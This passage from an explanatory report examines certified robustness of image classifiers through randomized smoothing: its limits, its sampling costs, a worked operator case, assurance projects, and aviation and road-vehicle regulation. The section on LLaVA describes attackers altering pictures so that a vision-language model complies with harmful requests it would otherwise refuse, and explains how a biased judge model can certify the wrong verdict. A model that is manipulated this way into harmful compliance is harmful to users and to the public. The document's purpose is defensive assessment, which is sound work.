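### Whether the answer was right to begin with

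A deployed system has only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. The certificate is still useful if the L2 size of the attacker's change has a known limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the received image has a certified radius above 1. The unaltered image then lies inside the certified ball around the received one, so both get the same answer, though that answer may be wrong.

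Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the votes for every input. With σ = 0.5, the formula certifies a radius of 0.34 everywhere, although the classifier ignores the image. An attacker who exceeds the assumed limit may move the image well inside the wrong class, where the altered image is also certified.

An operator might respond by accepting only answers with a large enough radius, but an attacker might then be able to make the system reject every photograph. A change of norm 1 can reduce the certified radius by as much as 1, so a photograph that started with a radius of 1.5 may be left with only 0.5. If the system rejects everything below 1, only photographs with an original radius of at least 2 are sure to get through, even before allowing for sampling error. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, no photograph can have a certified radius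 of 2, so none is sure to get through. The system would still never accept an answer that differs from the one for the unaltered image.

### Enough noisy copies in the time available

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who switches off the noise to save time loses it. Using few noisy copies also limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.75. A radius of 1 requires at least 301 copies that all agree, which would take about a third of a second at the speed Cohen and colleagues measured in 2019. A car at 25 mph travels nearly four meters in that time.

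Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, estimate how the average certified radius depends on the number of copies n. As a share of the radius with unlimited copies, it is roughly

1 − 1.64z/√n,

where z is 3.29 for the usual 0.1% chance of error. This gives 46% for 100 copies, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The estimate assumes that the leading answer gets at least 70% of the votes on nearly all images.

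Seferis and colleagues tested the method on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. Attackers can alter a picture so that such a model complies with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A second model labelled the reply to each noisy copy of the picture as harmful or harmless, and the majority label became the result. On four graphics processors, up to about 50 copies took 1.6 seconds, about as long as a single reply, because the copies ran in parallel. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and gave about half the certified radius that 10,000 copies give, while 1,000 copies took 38 seconds. They note that a busy service may not have the spare capacity to run copies in parallel.

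The proof of their guarantee also assumes that the second model mislabels harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. Suppose it instead calls 40% of harmful replies harmless but never calls a harmless reply harmful. If 60% of the replies are harmful, 64% of the votes will be "harmless", and the system will certify the wrong verdict.

The noise lowers performance, which tempts operators to turn it down. In *Beyond Classification*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) added noise to pictures, removed it with a diffusion model and gave the result to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. With strong noise, the smallest version's accuracy on a classification task fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, and errors in estimating distance from a picture rose by up to 57%. They describe no majority vote, which might have recovered some of these losses. Weak noise barely lowered performance, but accuracy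 with it was only 2.2% under the strongest of three attacks, none of which changed any pixel value by more than 3/255.

### A case with 1,000 photographs

Suppose an operator has 1,000 new photographs from the same source as ImageNet's test set and uses the 2019 classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.5. The classifier's published certified accuracy is 57% at radius 0 and 37% at radius 1, so the operator can expect about 370 photographs to have both a correct answer and a certified radius of at least 1. Because the published curve was measured on only 500 photographs, the number could easily be between 320 and 420.

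The operator can claim that, for about 370 of the photographs, no accidental or deliberate change with a norm below 1 can alter the smoothed classifier's correct answer. This includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. The claim holds even if the operator never computes the individual radii, because it is only about how many photographs are protected.

Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a set of 1,000 could easily include a false one. An operator who needs all 1,000 to hold can lower the limit to one in a million per certificate. The chance that any of them is false is then at most 0.1%, and the largest possible radius falls only from 1.91 to 1.82.

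Of the other 630 photographs, about 200 get a correct answer with a smaller certified radius, and their answers may hold under much larger changes. The remaining 430 get a wrong answer or none even without an attack. The curve therefore doesn't show that the 630 are vulnerable. It also doesn't show that 37% of attacks fail, because it doesn't count attacks.

The operator also can't use certified accuracy to judge how far to trust a certified answer, because it leaves out wrong answers that have certificates. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 photographs have a certified radius of at least 1, and 370 of those answers are correct. The other 30, about one in 13 of the certified answers, would be wrong. Researchers rarely need this error rate because they have the correct labels, but an operator needs it for every decision based on a certificate.

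A better base classifier improves the numbers without changing what they mean. With the large classifier that Sun, Mao and Vechev used, the expected number of photographs with a correct answer and a certified radius of 1 or more rises from 370 to 524 per 1,000. Different weather can lower that number by more than the better classifier raises it. Judging by the average certified radius in ImageNet-C's fog, at most 13 of 1,000 foggy photographs would have a correct answer and a radius of 1 or more.

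### Security or security theater

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security, partly because certified regions are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks. The experiments with human observers support this claim about size.

Another objection is that a radius of 2 conveys little unless the user knows how far apart the images in the dataset are. All the other images might be within that distance, or none of them. This is true, but anyone can measure the distances in a given dataset. A radius of 2 is too large for some pairs of handwritten digits but tiny compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

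Cullen and colleagues also worry that a company may conclude from the word "guarantee" that it needs no further protection, even though certificates don't cover rotations and other changes. Certificates can also help an attacker who sees them, because they show where not to search for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

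Defenders of certification can reply that an incomplete guarantee is still a guarantee. Researchers broke defense after defense that had only passed tests, and a correct proof can't suffer that fate within its stated limits. An attacker facing a certified radius of 2 has to make a larger change or a different kind of change, and may be easier to catch as a result. Certificates also make it possible to compare models. If two classifiers survive an attack equally often, the attack may simply have suited one of them badly. Certified accuracy doesn't depend on anyone's skill as an attacker. (It does depend on how tight the proof is, so a comparison between two smoothed classifiers is more informative than one between smoothing and a different method.)

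Cullen and colleagues accept that any improvement helps, but they expect overconfidence to cancel the benefit. They offer no evidence on how often this happens, and they describe research on certificates as still far from deployment. The danger of overconfidence seems greatest when a company advertises a model as "certified robust" without further detail. A reviewer can check a narrower claim, such as "no change with an L2 norm below 1 alters the answer on 37% of the test photographs."

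### Weighting robustness by how often inputs occur

A test set gives every photograph the same weight, but a deployed system meets some conditions constantly and others almost never. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, take this into account by estimating the probability that the classifier gets a randomly chosen input from real use wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and add up, over all regions,

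(probability that an input falls in the region) × (probability of a wrong answer there).

The first set of probabilities is called the operational profile. A sign-recognition system might operate in clear weather 95% of the time, in rain 4.5% and in fog 0.5%, with error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 40% respectively. Its overall error rate would be 0.34%, and fog would cause about 59% of the errors. More research on fog would help this operator more than a larger L2 radius in clear weather.

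Dong and colleagues measure robustness within a region as the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, instead of asking whether a single wrong answer exists. They argue that proving a region has no errors is rarely possible and usually unnecessary, because every practical application accepts some risk. To know the correct answer throughout a region, they keep it small compared with the distance between classes. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, every image within r of a labeled one should share its label. This uses the information about spacing that Cullen and colleagues find missing.

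A certified ball is easy to include in such a calculation because, if the answer at its center is correct, the error rate inside is zero, apart from the small chance that the certificate is false. But the balls contain very few of the images a system will meet. A one-pixel camera movement takes the next video frame far outside the ball, so certificates for 1,000 test photographs cover practically none of the photographs a moving camera will take later.

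Average performance supports a safety claim about weather and worn equipment, but a claim about attackers still needs a worst-case guarantee over the changes they can make, because they don't choose inputs at random.

Dong and colleagues also address how a classifier's correct answers relate to the safety of the whole system. They list the ways a vehicle could cause harm, trace each one back to combinations of component failures, and use this to work out how reliable the classifier has to be. They applied the method to simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. A misclassification can be harmless if another component, such as the memory for signs in the cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, makes up for it.

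### Failure rates in aviation and driving

Certification practice for large airliners limits the probability of a catastrophic failure condition to about one in a billion per flight hour. Human drivers on US roads are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles. Certified accuracies of 37% or even 64% cannot be compared directly with these rates, because a photograph without a certificate is not necessarily misclassified, and a misclassification need not cause an accident. The accident rate also depends on how often attacks occur.

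Accuracy without an attack is easier to compare, and it is already far too low. The 2019 classifier fails to give a correct answer on 430 of 1,000 ordinary photographs. Networks for narrower tasks do much better, but the traffic-sign networks that Saxena and colleagues tested still got up to one sign in 48 wrong.

Testing can't practically establish very low failure rates. If a system gets all of 1,000 randomly chosen test images right, the result shows with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure.

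The main obstacles to a safety claim are the difficulty of certifying every image and of guaranteeing that real changes stay inside the ball. The certificates' 0.1% error chance is a smaller obstacle, because lowering it to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius for 100,000 copies by only about 7%, from 3.81σ to 3.53σ.

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. Two independent detectors that each fail about once in 30,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. An attack can break this independence. If both detectors use the same camera image, one sticker may fool both, and an L2 certificate for either detector would not rule that out.

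### Projects that used robustness proofs

Engineers have used robustness proofs in real projects, mostly for small networks that process sensor readings. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace tried them on a network that estimates how long bearings in aircraft equipment will last. Ground crews use the estimates to plan maintenance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023) reports that mathematical verification gave concrete evidence of the network's stability, but that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs, which would include image classifiers.

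A satellite project shows how an assurance argument can fail between two stages of the same program. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes work on software that detects early signs of failure in reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn a satellite. Conventional code first summarizes measurements of speed and friction in two histograms. Two networks, each with a single hidden layer of ten units, then check for two kinds of fault. For networks this small, the verification program Marabou can always either prove that the classification stays the same throughout a range of inputs or find a counterexample.

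Domain experts helped choose the disturbances: random noise, slow sensor drift, lost data and a change in signal strength. All of these affect the raw measurements, but Marabou's ranges apply to the histograms. Longuet and colleagues could not verify the whole chain because nobody had designed the first stage for verification. A camera system has the same problem when the certificate covers pixel values but the disturbance happens on the road.

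At CERN, a network helps operators align crystals that steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. It checks radiation readings for telltale patterns while a crystal rotates. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) rejects the usual norm balls as a threat model because the data channels depend on one another. Operators also need the classification to stay stable throughout a scan, and certifying each time window separately would not address that requirement. The researchers therefore looked for disturbances that remain consistent from one window to the next.

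None of these systems classifies photographs, and the first and third support people who make the final decision. The systems' developers also began with the disturbances that matter in use, then looked for a way to test or prove robustness against them. Work on L2 certificates for images has mostly started instead with the norm that the mathematics can handle.

### What official documents ask for

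No major standard or regulation sets a minimum certified radius. The most relevant standard is ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, which covers the use of formal methods to assess neural networks. It describes how to check properties such as stability, which means that the output stays the same throughout a defined set of inputs. The user has to choose that set and decide what result is good enough. The set can be an L2 ball, but the standard does not establish that an L2 ball is the right choice for a given product.

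In its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA asks applicants to verify that a trained model is stable throughout its declared operating conditions, including rare and extreme cases and disturbances such as sensor noise. A separate objective covers adverse conditions (such as snow and fog for cameras), inputs from outside the operating conditions, and adversarial test cases. EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. A certified radius is a local result, so it could support part of an application but could not cover all the operating conditions.

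Aviation rules were still changing in late 2026. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It published a third version of the concept paper for comment in June 2026, and EASA (2026) says this version extends the guidance to advanced automation, which may operate with no person present. A joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was also still in development when *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (Kirov, 2026) described the barriers to certifying such software. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the aim as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain".

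ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It calls for a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the AI parts of a vehicle are acceptably safe. A certified radius could be part of that evidence, but the developer would still have to explain why the L2 norm matches hazards on the road. Binding international rules were further off. In June 2026, countries negotiating UN vehicle regulations were still discussing which AI risks to list, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments on AI-09-06* (2026) record that France wanted to keep adversarial manipulation of inputs on the list.

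In its 2025 guide to machine learning attacks and defenses (AI 100-2), the US standards agency NIST lists randomized smoothing among the main defenses against altered inputs, along with adversarial training and formal verification. The guide provides common terms and an overview of known methods, and compliance with it is voluntary.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must cope with errors and faults as far as possible and, where appropriate, have measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article specifies no perturbation norm or threshold, and leaves the details largely to technical standards.

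Those standards were late, and the EU postponed the obligations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act, and it took effect on July 27, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. One reason for the postponement was to give companies access to the standards before they have to comply. Until then, a company that wants to use certified radii as evidence has to justify its own choice of norm, radius and share of images that need a certificate.
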